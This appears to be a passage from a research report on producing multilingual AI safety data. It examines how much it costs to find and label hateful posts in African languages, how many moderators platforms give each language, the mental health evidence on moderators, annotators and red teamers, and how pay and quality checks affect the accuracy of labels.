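Labelling a tweet may take less than a minute. At 15 seconds per tweet, the costs fall by three quarters, but the Kenyan data is still more than six times as expensive as the German data. The share of Kenyan tweets that are hateful is also uncertain because it rests on just 31 out of 20,000. Tonneau and colleagues say their budget kept them from labelling more.

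Narrower harms are rarer still. *ALTO* is about technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which includes threats against women and the publication of their private details. It reports that only 17 of HateDay's 45,000 items from Kenya were of this kind, or about one in 2,650. Tonneau and colleagues put their Kenyan sample at 20,000, which would make it about one in 1,180. If three annotators each labeled every item, at a minute per label, finding a single case would take them between 59 and 132 hours in total.

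Almost nobody pays this price, and researchers usually search instead for words that tend to appear in hateful posts. Muhammad and colleagues used 24 hate keywords for Swahili and 264 for Kinyarwanda, and social media influencers asked their followers to suggest more. Twitter's search tool supported only two of the 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team also searched by location and user name. They also had to build their own software to identify each post's language, another fixed cost that an English project would largely avoid.

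Keywords weren't always enough, so in eight of the 15 languages, annotators first picked out posts that looked hateful or abusive, and only those were fully labelled. This saves a lot of reading. At the Kenyan rate, three people who read everything produce about 1,935 labels for each hateful post they find. If one person reads everything and passes on four suspicious posts for every one that turns out to be hateful, the total is 645 first readings plus 12 labels, or about a third as much work. But if the first reader misses a hateful post, it never gets fully labelled.

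Both methods change what the dataset contains. In AfriHate's Swahili data, 19% of posts are hateful, more than 100 times the share in the random Kenyan tweets, though the two samples differ in language and period. Native speakers collected all the Twi tweets by keyword and from accounts known for abuse, and only 180 of about 3,900 are neutral, so a classifier trained on them has few examples of ordinary conversation to learn from.

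The choice of keywords also affects which victims appear. Of AfriHate's 2,940 hateful posts in Tigrinya, annotators marked 2,251 as political and none as attacks on gender. The keyword search probably missed such attacks, since gender was among the most common targets in HateDay's random samples, though gendered hate may be rare in Tigrinya. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of selection bias is unavoidable.

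*ALTO* used its roughly 1,000 annotations per language more selectively. Its partner organisations ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger, where people could report abuse they had seen. Participation was uneven, so the team added keyword searches on X, bringing the Swahili total to 4,798 items. They then used active learning, in which a model trained on the first labels helps choose what people should label next. One measure they used was the model's uncertainty, scored from 0 to 1. A post that the model rates 50% likely to be harmful scores 1, while one rated 1% likely scores about 0.08 and is a lower priority for labelling. For some of the choices, the team also favoured posts unlike those already labelled.

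Gender-based violence made up 38% of the Swahili items the team used in its experiments. Annotating 1,000 randomly sampled items would probably have turned up one case or none. But active learning can only choose from the pool it is given, and a type of abuse that nobody reports and no keyword matches never enters that pool.

### How many moderators does each language get?

Platforms with moderators don't have to search for suspicious posts, because user reports and automatic filters supply them all day, and each moderation decision can become a label. The number of moderators working in a language is therefore a rough guide to how much labelled data a platform can collect in that language and how much it is willing to spend on it.

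Most public data on moderation capacity by language comes from reports required by the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that large platforms must report their moderation capacity for the EU's 24 official languages. The law doesn't require a figure for Swahili, Amharic or Wolof. The reports can show whether companies treat languages unequally, but not how badly the least-resourced languages fare.

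*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators in these reports with the amount of content in each language. Relative to content, languages spoken mainly in the Global South received on average 7.5% as many moderators as English on X, formerly Twitter, and 55% as many on YouTube. The Media Leader puts the figures for X at 9% for Portuguese and 7% each for Arabic and Spanish. Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of digital text, so neither a small population nor a lack of data can explain its low figure. However, these are EU reports, and they may leave out moderators who work only on Latin American posts.

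The number of users is also a poor predictor. Italian had about as many moderators on X as Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. According to a summary of *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, X had no moderators for the national languages of about 16 million of its users in the EU. The figures were 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat. These counts cover 2023 and 2024 and treat unreported languages as having no moderators.

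*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that X's moderators could have reviewed about 25% of hateful tweets in German and about 1% in Spanish. The estimate is based on the staffing that X reported for August to October 2023 and the assumption that 31% of moderation work concerns hate speech.

Later reports show few signs of improvement. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, compared reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube from late 2024 and early 2025, and found that capacity for less widely spoken languages was still very limited. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, but none for Maltese or Irish, both official EU languages. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that the total had fallen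 41% to 3,738 by the first half of 2026, which is one moderator for about 50,000 monthly users. The total doesn't show which languages lost moderators.

### Why companies spend so little

The simplest explanation is that these languages bring in little money. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* describes African countries as marginal to companies' profits, and links this to how few moderators and AI tools those countries get. Nicholas and Bhatia argue that investing in languages spoken mostly in poorer countries may not be profitable, even when the languages have hundreds of millions of speakers. Such languages can also cost more to serve. Peppin and colleagues note that chatbots split text in many non-Latin scripts into more pieces, called tokens, so the same sentence takes more computation.

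Nicholas and Bhatia also see a free-rider problem. Anyone can use a public dataset without using it up, so each company would rather let someone else pay for it. They give the example of EVALITA, a regular Italian-language research competition that produced datasets Google then used to evaluate and improve its own moderation. This explains why companies publish little data, but it explains less convincingly why they don't make any. A company that kept its labels private would get all of the benefit. If it still doesn't buy them, it presumably expects the benefit to be small.

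Researchers also have weak incentives to work on languages other than English. Nicholas and Bhatia looked at 5,290 papers published by the main professional association for language technology between May 2022 and January 2023. The abstracts of 4,720 papers named no language, which almost always means English, and another 311 named English. German came next, with 27. Work on other languages is harder and attracts less attention and funding, so fewer people do it.

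### Facebook in Ethiopia

The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, from 2020 to 2022, is a well-documented case of thin language coverage in an emergency. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told a British parliamentary committee in October 2021 that Ethiopians spoke six languages and that Facebook's safety systems supported two of them. Meta said the following month that it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Both statements may be true, because Haugen was talking about systems that include automated detection, and a company can hire reviewers for a language in which it has no working classifier. Those four languages are among the most widely spoken in Ethiopia, but the country has more than 80, so many people were still left out.

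The price of labels can't explain the gap. Muhammad and colleagues later published 19,722 labelled posts in those four languages, with four annotators per post. At one minute per label and $18 an hour, the labelling would cost about $24,000. Even if finding the posts and running the teams had cost ten times as much, the total would have been trivial for Facebook, whose 2020 revenue was about $86 billion.

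The company had also been warned. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion article about a lawsuit over Facebook's role in the war, that nearly a year before the fighting a United Nations expert urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for reporting dangerous posts. Facebook had Ethiopian "trusted partners" who could flag content, but some of them said it was complacent about their reports. Gathimba also writes that the company preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removal could lower its measures of user engagement. Meta says it has invested heavily in moderation and works with local experts. If the partners' account is right, better data would have solved only part of the problem, because people who spoke the languages had already found and reported the posts.

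## What does labelling toxic content do to people?

Sama's moderators in Nairobi reviewed Facebook posts about the war in Ethiopia, and some of them say the work made them ill. Surveys of moderators in other countries also find high rates of distress. But none of these surveys tested people before they took the job, so they can't show how much of the distress the job caused. There is much less evidence about annotators who label text, and even less about red teamers.

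### Symptoms that workers describe

For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked in moderation, data labelling or red teaming, and interviewed 22. Some had intrusive thoughts (unwanted memories or images that keep coming back). Two respondents kept revisiting past decisions outside working hours and felt guilty about their work. Others described hypervigilance, or constant alertness to danger. One could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts that involved crimes against children or severe violence. Another had become less compassionate, and a third felt both hardened and oversensitive.

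Former moderators also describe withdrawing from other people. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, draws on consultations with workers, organisers and researchers in Africa and Asia. Former moderators who were consulted said they couldn't stop thinking about what they had seen and struggled to return to their personal and social lives.

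Moral injury is guilt or shame at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's values. A moderator might feel it after leaving a cruel post online because the platform's rules allowed it. Soldiers and medical staff can suffer from it too.

On average, the symptoms reported in *AURA* were mild. Respondents rated their sleep 3.46 out of 5, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts scored 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare. People who worked longer without a break slept worse. The correlation was 0.43, so time worked without a break accounts for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. However, the survey covered only people still doing such work, so it missed anyone who had left because of it.

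Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) include intrusive memories, avoidance and hypervigilance. The standard American diagnostic manual accepts repeated exposure through a screen as a possible cause only if it is part of someone's job. A moderator can therefore qualify for the diagnosis when an ordinary Facebook user who saw the same videos would not. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator diagnosed with PTSD, but a single case doesn't show how many moderators develop the disorder.

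### How common is distress among moderators?

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) reports how 188 moderators scored on a ten-question test of distress that covers anxiety, depression, trauma and everyday functioning. About 35% scored in the moderate-to-severe range and 7% in the healthy range. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Moderators who were struggling may have been keener to take part, so these rates could be too high.

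Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the test at one company, where 160 of about 200 moderators answered. This time 24% had moderate-to-severe distress and another 24% were in the healthy range. The high response rate may explain part of the improvement, but these moderators were also younger, had spent less than half as long in the job and mostly lived in Asia. The survey was anonymous, but their employer sent out the link, which may have made some of them cautious.

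*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 166 moderators from contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines filled in questionnaires. In the second, trained interviewers also assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area, along with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support and didn't expect to see distressing material.

| Group | People | Method | Result |
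|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators, open online survey | 188 | Questionnaire | 34.6% moderate-to-severe distress |
| Moderators at one company | 160 | Questionnaire | 24.4% moderate-to-severe distress |
| Moderators in Asia and Latin America | 166 | Questionnaire | 25.9% probable PTSD, 48.5% probable depression |
| US moderators | 19 | Questionnaire | 26.3% probable PTSD, 42.1% probable depression |
| US moderators | 19 | Clinical interview | 5.3% PTSD, 15.8% mood disorder |
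| US data labellers and support staff | 26 | Questionnaire | 15.4% probable PTSD, 30.8% probable depression |
| US data labellers and support staff | 26 | Clinical interview | No PTSD, no mood disorder |

The measured rate of PTSD depends heavily on the method. Five of the 19 American moderators scored over the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed only one. Clinical interviews are more reliable, so the 25.9% in the larger group is probably too high as well. But one case in 19 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 26%.

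Moderators did worse on some measures than the comparison group of labellers and support staff. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the comparison group. Seventeen had at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble, compared with half of the comparison group. The difference on the PTSD and depression questionnaires was too small to rule out chance, and the comparison group had more alcohol problems. Eleven moderators had suffered major depression at some point, but some may have had it before they took the job.

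Moderators and the comparison group differed most in interviewer-rated PTSD severity. On a scale from 0 to 80, moderators averaged about 5 and the comparison group averaged 0.04. This difference is partly a result of the scoring. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people whose experiences counted as a trauma under the diagnostic manual. Only one of the 26 people in the comparison group qualified, so the other 25 scored zero, whatever symptoms they had.

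More frequent exposure seems to go with more distress, but the evidence is mixed. In both surveys that used the ten-question test, moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who rarely saw it. In the first survey, the link was no longer significant after accounting for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and feeling bad about taking breaks. Both surveys relied on moderators' own estimates of their exposure, and someone who is already unwell may count more posts as distressing. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link with daily hours of exposure, but most of their moderators spent about four hours or less on distressing content, which left little variation to study.

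Moderation may also be better than the alternatives for some people. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 moderators had previously worked in customer support, and half of them said the move had improved their wellbeing.

### The diagnoses in Kenya

The highest rates of PTSD come from a lawsuit against Meta and Sama in Kenya. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. He assessed the 144 claimants who volunteered, out of 185. Even if none of the others had PTSD, the rate among all claimants would be about three quarters, far higher than in any of the surveys above.

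The diagnoses are evidence that many of these people are ill, but they can't be used to estimate how common illness is among all Facebook moderators. Moderators who felt harmed had more reason to join the lawsuit and volunteer for an assessment, and their claims depended partly on the assessment's result.

The assessments also had no comparison group. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that dozens of the moderators were migrants and refugees, including one who had survived torture and prison in Ethiopia before he took the job. To separate the effects of the work from those of war, exile and unemployment, researchers would have to assess people with similar histories who had never been moderators.

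The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation for the workers.

### Annotators who only read

Many annotators only read toxic content, while moderators often watch videos, but reading can still be distressing. All four Sama employees whom TIME interviewed about the OpenAI contract said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse.

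Two results from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seem to conflict. In a 2021 survey, 30.2% of annotators said that toxic text affected them "much more" than similar tasks did, and another 32.1% said "a bit more". In DeepMind's 2022 pilot studies for Sparrow, a chatbot trained on people's judgements, few participants reported harm.

Both results can be true. The 2021 survey asked for a comparison, and a person can find toxic text harder than other labelling without suffering lasting harm. The material probably differed as well. The 2021 annotators were judging toxic text, whereas the Sparrow participants were talking to a chatbot that DeepMind had designed to be polite, and could partly steer the conversation. Neither result shows whether symptoms lasted.

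The share of harmful text also varies widely between projects. Less than 1% of HateDay's random tweets were hateful, while nearly all of AfriHate's Twi tweets were hateful or abusive. Searching for hateful posts removes the harmless ones that would have given annotators a rest. If a project needs 1,000 hateful posts, its annotators have to read that many whether or not it searches for them. It is unclear whether reading them in a week does more damage than reading them over several months.

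### Why red teaming may add a harm of its own

Unlike moderators, who judge what others have made, red teamers help to make the harmful content. One red teamer in *AURA* read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then shared this with their team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another red teamer found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts, because they hadn't come up with the words themselves.

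Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call red teaming "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. A red teamer plays a malicious person, gets the model to respond, documents the harm and starts again. They argue that taking part in something harmful can affect people differently from watching it, because taking part changes how they see themselves. Their evidence includes studies of American veterans, in which those who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than those who hadn't, even after the researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen.

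Red teaming may be stressful even if it hurts no one. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a question wrong. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when they could communicate with her only through text.

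The argument is plausible, but it relies on analogies. Killing a person is very different from typing a prompt, and stress during an experiment isn't a lasting illness. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. They also overstate the evidence on moderators, saying that Spence and colleagues found moderate-to-severe distress in 93.1% of respondents. The correct figure is 34.6%, while 93.1% is the share who scored outside the healthy range.

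There are few direct measurements. Only nine of the *AURA* survey respondents did any red teaming, and four of them also moderated and labelled content, so it is hard to tell which job caused their symptoms. Their exposure was also lower, at a median of 15 hours a week, compared with 30 to 40 hours for most of the full sample.

Multilingual safety projects could run a better test by comparing people who write harmful prompts with people who only label them. For example, a second group could have labelled the harmful prompts that native speakers wrote for Aakanksha and colleagues. Writers in languages with little safety data may have to invent more of the material themselves, because prepared lists of prompts, like the one that helped the red teamer in *AURA*, are harder to find.

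### Working in a less-resourced language

People who review content in a less-resourced language often come from the place where the violence they see is happening. Hellerstein interviewed an Ethiopian moderator at Sama whom she calls Wabe. In January 2022 he opened a Facebook livestream of a massacre in Ethiopia and recognised some of the victims as friends he had grown up with. He asked his supervisor for a five-minute break and she refused. He walked out anyway and cried outside the building for 20 minutes. He later had thoughts of suicide, but he couldn't safely return to Ethiopia and needed the job.

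An English-language moderator could have a similar experience, but a company with thousands of English speakers can more easily give footage from one country to reviewers from another. When nearly all of a language's speakers come from one region, the company may have no reviewers from elsewhere.

The evidence for this is testimony and reasoning, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. None of the surveys above breaks down its results by the language people worked in. Gauthier and colleagues, like Spence and DeMarco, studied only people who knew English. Their results may not apply to moderators who know little English and may have fewer other job options.

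Annotators can also belong to the group under attack. One red teamer in *AURA* wanted diverse teams, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. *ALTO* recruited only women to label online abuse, much of it directed at women. Being women probably helped them understand the posts, but it may also have made the work more personal. Spence and colleagues found more distress among female moderators than male ones, but women report more mental health problems in general, so the content may not be the reason.

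Small teams make it difficult to share the burden. If every post needs three labels, each annotator in a team of 11, the largest in AfriHate, has to read 27% of the posts, while each annotator in a team of three, the smallest, has to read all of them. The right to skip a post is also less useful in a team of three, because no fourth annotator can label it instead and the two remaining labels may disagree.

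Help is also harder to find. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) lists the range of cultures and languages and the limited supply of mental health professionals as obstacles to supporting reviewers. Participants in GIZ's African consultations also reported a lack of specialists who understood moderators' distress, and said stigma made things worse. The review found only a few recent studies of reviewers' wellbeing and little agreement on what to measure.

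### What trials of protective measures have found

Meta lets moderators blur images or turn them grey. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested both on 309 people, few of whom had ever been moderators. They randomly assigned each person to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, in normal, grey or blurred form. Participants judged whether each image broke Facebook's rules, then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

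Neither treatment reduced anxiety, negative mood or intrusive memories. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't help. In a second study, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% preferred normal images, and those who chose altered ones did no better.

In an earlier trial that Lewitzka and colleagues summarise, real moderators worked with normal images for two weeks and then with altered ones for another two. Grey images improved positive mood and blurred images worsened it, but neither changed negative mood. The moderators knew the images had changed, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. A trial of about half an hour can't rule out benefits over months of work, but it weakens the case for relying on these tools.

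Most safety data is text, which makes *HateBuffer* (2025) more relevant to annotators. It tested software that alters hateful comments to make them less upsetting. Eighty people played moderators for a fictional news site. Those who used the software found the comments less hateful, but their mood and fatigue were no better than the control group's. Their decisions were at least as accurate. However, annotators who have to rate a comment's severity might rate a softened version too low.

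Mental techniques have done no better. Some guides for journalists recommend imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 202 people and found no effect on anxiety, mood or intrusive thoughts. Another team showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported more stress.

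The evidence for trauma training is weaker than you might expect from the number of participants. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators, almost all in Southeast Asia or India. They worked for the vendor TaskUs, as did all six researchers. During paid working time, the moderators could attend sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from contact with other people's suffering) stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50.

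The study had no control group, however, and only 131 people provided data at the last stage, 11 to 16 months into the job. These 131 had started with slightly less stress than the others, which makes the overall average look more stable than it was. Among them, secondary traumatic stress rose from 20.2 to 21.2 and burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0, although the paper's abstract describes a decline in burnout. Both increases are small, and the training may have helped if stress would otherwise have risen further.

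Counselling had mixed results at the company that Spence and DeMarco studied. Moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. About 61% of all the moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard. The comparison could hide a benefit, because moderators chose whether to use the service and those who felt worst may have been the most likely to go.

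Limits on daily hours have only indirect support, such as the link *AURA* reports between long uninterrupted work and poor sleep. No trial appears to have tested a right to skip items. Skipping can also cost workers money, since those on piece rates earn nothing for a skipped item. And if annotators skip the worst material, the dataset may contain few examples of the most serious harm.

A vendor could cheaply test shorter shifts and a paid right to skip by randomly giving some annotators one or the other, then comparing their symptoms with those of the other annotators after several months.

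### Secrecy and short contracts

Many workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal details of their job. Participants in GIZ's African consultations said that managers often interpret these agreements as a ban on even informal conversations about distress. A worker may then feel unable to tell a relative or an outside therapist what upset them.

Some data support the idea that keeping silent about the work does harm. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with fewer people had more severe symptoms of depression and, among those with a history of trauma, of PTSD. The smaller American sample showed no clear link, and people who are unwell may talk to others less, which could explain the international result. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who worried about the confidentiality of their employer's support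 service had more distress and more secondary trauma, though this survey also can't show which came first.

According to GIZ, workers in Indonesia who take wellness breaks get lower productivity scores or have to make up the time with unpaid overtime. The four Sama employees who spoke to TIME said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to be productive. Sama replied that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time.

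Conditions were better among the *AURA* respondents, whom Zhang and colleagues reached partly through companies willing to distribute the survey. All the respondents had access to professional support and 72% used it, though only five of the nine red teamers did. One interviewee found the sessions a waste of time because the rules didn't allow discussion of problems unrelated to work.

When contracts are short, support can end while workers still have symptoms. GIZ describes contracts of less than six months, and fixed terms in Kenya that run out before workers qualify for regular benefits. Many of the Kenyan moderators with PTSD were diagnosed at least a year after leaving the job. The four people who labelled texts for *Directed Social Regard* worked for eight weeks, so counselling that stopped on their last day would have missed any symptoms that appeared later.

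## Do pay and quality checks produce accurate labels?

Annotators who are tired, hurried or badly paid may label less accurately. Higher pay helps when people can do better by trying harder, but does little when they lack the knowledge or skill. Quality checks can catch carelessness, but many reward agreement between annotators, so they tend to miss shared mistakes. Most experiments on these questions used English-language tasks on Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and few involved harmful text. They show how incentives work in general but don't measure the accuracy of any particular safety dataset.

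### When higher pay helps

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In one, workers put traffic-camera pictures in chronological order, and in the other they looked for words in puzzles. Workers on higher rates did more tasks but didn't do them any better. They also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than people on lower rates. The method of payment did affect quality, as paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word.

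*The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) compared American and Indian workers on the same platform, but accounts of its results conflict. Litman writes in *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk* that pay did not change the reliability of survey answers in either country. Social media posts about the paper, collected by Altmetric, say that quality did depend on pay once pay was near the minimum wage. Reliability here means answering similar questions similarly, which workers can do while being wrong. Litman also looked at 30 other studies and found that badly paid workers spent less time on each question and more often quit before the end.

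Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, explain why such results differ. They asked 1,000 workers to find 20 spelling mistakes in an article for 50 cents. Workers who could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally did just as well, but they cost $1.50 each instead of $0.97 on average. In a follow-up, a 5-cent bonus had little effect, and so did one that required finding every mistake the others had found.

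The researchers then tried a one-dollar bonus on other tasks.

| Task | Workers | Did people who took longer do better? | Did the bonus help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | Hardly |
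| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | 400 | No | No |

The handwriting was so easy that workers without a bonus already got 95% of it right. They got only 75% of the speech right, but listening for longer didn't help people who couldn't understand the accent.

Some safety labelling is difficult because it takes effort, and some because it takes knowledge the annotator may lack. An annotator who reads all of a long passage will notice threats that a hurried one misses, so a bonus might help. But an annotator who has never heard *aboki* used as an insult won't learn it by spending longer on the post. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small, cheap pilot at fixed pay to see whether the people who take longer give better answers.

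Workers' beliefs about whether their work will be rejected also affect how well they do it. When Ho and colleagues promised to pay anyone who found at least one spelling mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than those who weren't given this promise. Without it, workers apparently did more than necessary for fear of earning nothing. This could explain why higher pay improved work in this study but not in Mason and Watts's, where the instructions may have made it clearer what was good enough.

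Other studies also report mixed results on pay. Yin, Chen and Sun, in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort, but their smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and they had no group without a bonus. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the level and the structure of pay substantially affected effort and attention. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73% said bonuses made them try harder, and 49% said the same of higher pay. Some doubted that they would receive a promised bonus.

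Clear instructions may improve label accuracy more than extra pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people judge whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. One group got precise rules, for example that ramps need a handrail. Another was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help, and a third got incomplete rules. Half the annotators could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

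| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Precise rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| General standard only | 74.9% |
| All annotators with a bonus | 80.1% |
| All annotators without a bonus | 78.2% |

The comparison favours the precise rules because a researcher had used them to decide which answers were correct. People with only the general standard could lose points for a sensible judgement about a ramp with no handrail. Annotators for an AI company are in much the same position, though, since the company's guidelines define the right answer. Vague instructions also make a bonus less fair, because someone with 74.9% accuracy has about a 52% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, compared with 84% for someone with 85.6% accuracy.

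### Paying for speed

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a more general difficulty, the multitask problem. Many jobs have several parts, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the parts compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured parts draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better with a flat wage, even though it doesn't directly reward hard work.

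In annotation, speed is easy to measure and care is not. Suppose an annotator earns 7 cents per passage and can work carefully or hurriedly:

| | Careful | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Passages per hour | 20 | 30 |
| Share labelled correctly | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong labels per hour | 1 | 4.5 |
| Earnings per hour | $1.40 | $2.10 |

The careful annotator earns a third less than the hurried one. The buyer pays 7 cents per label, right or wrong, so each correct label costs 7.4 cents from the careful annotator and 8.2 cents from the hurried one. An hourly wage would remove the reason to rush, but it would also let someone spend ten minutes on each passage.

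A daily target works like a piece rate for anyone close to missing it. Sama's commission on the OpenAI contract depended on accuracy as well as speed, which is one remedy for the multitask problem. This remedy depends on how well accuracy is measured, because an annotator earns no extra commission for avoiding mistakes that the checks would miss.

Time tracking can go wrong in the same way. In 2023 an annotator in Nigeria told the news site Context that his employer, Hugo, tracked his working day to the second and could penalise him if he stopped using his mouse. When he finished a task early, he had to keep clicking until his eight hours were up. Hugo said it limits the working day to eight hours and pays for overtime that clients request.

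### Rejected work

On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task can reject the result. The worker then earns nothing for it and gets a lower approval rating. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers weigh up the following:

expected benefit = base pay × chance of acceptance + bonus × chance of the bonus − cost of the effort

Both chances depend on how good the worker thinks the work has to be. Rejection therefore encourages care only if careless work is much more likely to fail than careful work. In the example above, suppose the buyer rejects exactly the 5% of careful labels that are wrong. The careful annotator is then paid for 19 labels an hour. To hold the hurried annotator to 19 paid labels an hour, the buyer would have to reject 37% of the hurried labels, although only 15% of them are wrong.

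When a buyer rejects a task, the worker loses the payment and their approval rating falls. Many tasks are open only to workers with high ratings, and some researchers require more than 98%. A worker with 100 finished tasks can have only one rejection and still meet that requirement. People in that position have good reason to choose the label they expect the buyer to accept, even when they think another is right.

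Frequent rejection can also push workers to take on more tasks. An Indian worker told Context that perhaps two in ten of his tasks were approved, so he had to do more of them to make $10 to $30 a day. He also sometimes rented out his account to other workers, so a buyer who relied on his approval rating could get labels from someone else.

Researchers can instead pay everyone and discard the bad work. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers paid all 41 crowd workers but had to discard 23 workers' answers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples. The students were also more accurate than crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English, although the difference could be due to chance.

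### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer. A manager mixes gold questions into the ordinary work and counts how many each annotator gets right. Annotators who do badly may lose a bonus, get more training or have to leave. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took four test questions from items on which people had agreed very strongly in an earlier round.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that the questions used to test annotators should have highly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. If annotators can recognize the test questions, they can answer those carefully and rush everything else.

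In one of their models, an annotator either pays attention to a question or answers it by tossing a coin. If someone who always pays attention gets 95% of gold questions right, someone who pays attention half the time gets 72.5%. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, the first annotator passes 99% of the time and the second 45%. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 32, the second annotator's chance of passing falls to about 19%. Four gold questions are enough to catch someone who answers at random, but catching someone whose attention wanders takes many more.

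Gold questions can also mark correct answers as wrong. If a northern Hausa speaker writes the answer key and marks a post containing *aboki* as neutral, a southern annotator who correctly labels it an insult fails the question. Choosing only items that nearly everyone agrees on reduces this risk, but the test is then a poor measure of how annotators handle difficult posts.

Comparison data is even harder to check, because two careful people may prefer different answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that expert checks perform poorly for this reason, and propose checking whether an annotator's choices are consistent with one another. This method doesn't penalise unusual opinions, but it can't catch someone who consistently applies the wrong rule.

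In a team of three people who know one another, annotators can compare notes and work out which items are tests. Often the language lead is the only other person on the project who knows the language well enough to write the answer key. If the lead recruited friends or former classmates, the key may contain the same misunderstandings as the annotators' labels.

### Rewarding agreement

Many projects have no answer key, so they compare annotators with one another. The simplest method is an agreement threshold, such as the alpha of 0.7 that Tonneau and colleagues required on practice posts. A group that falls short can discuss its disagreements and try again.

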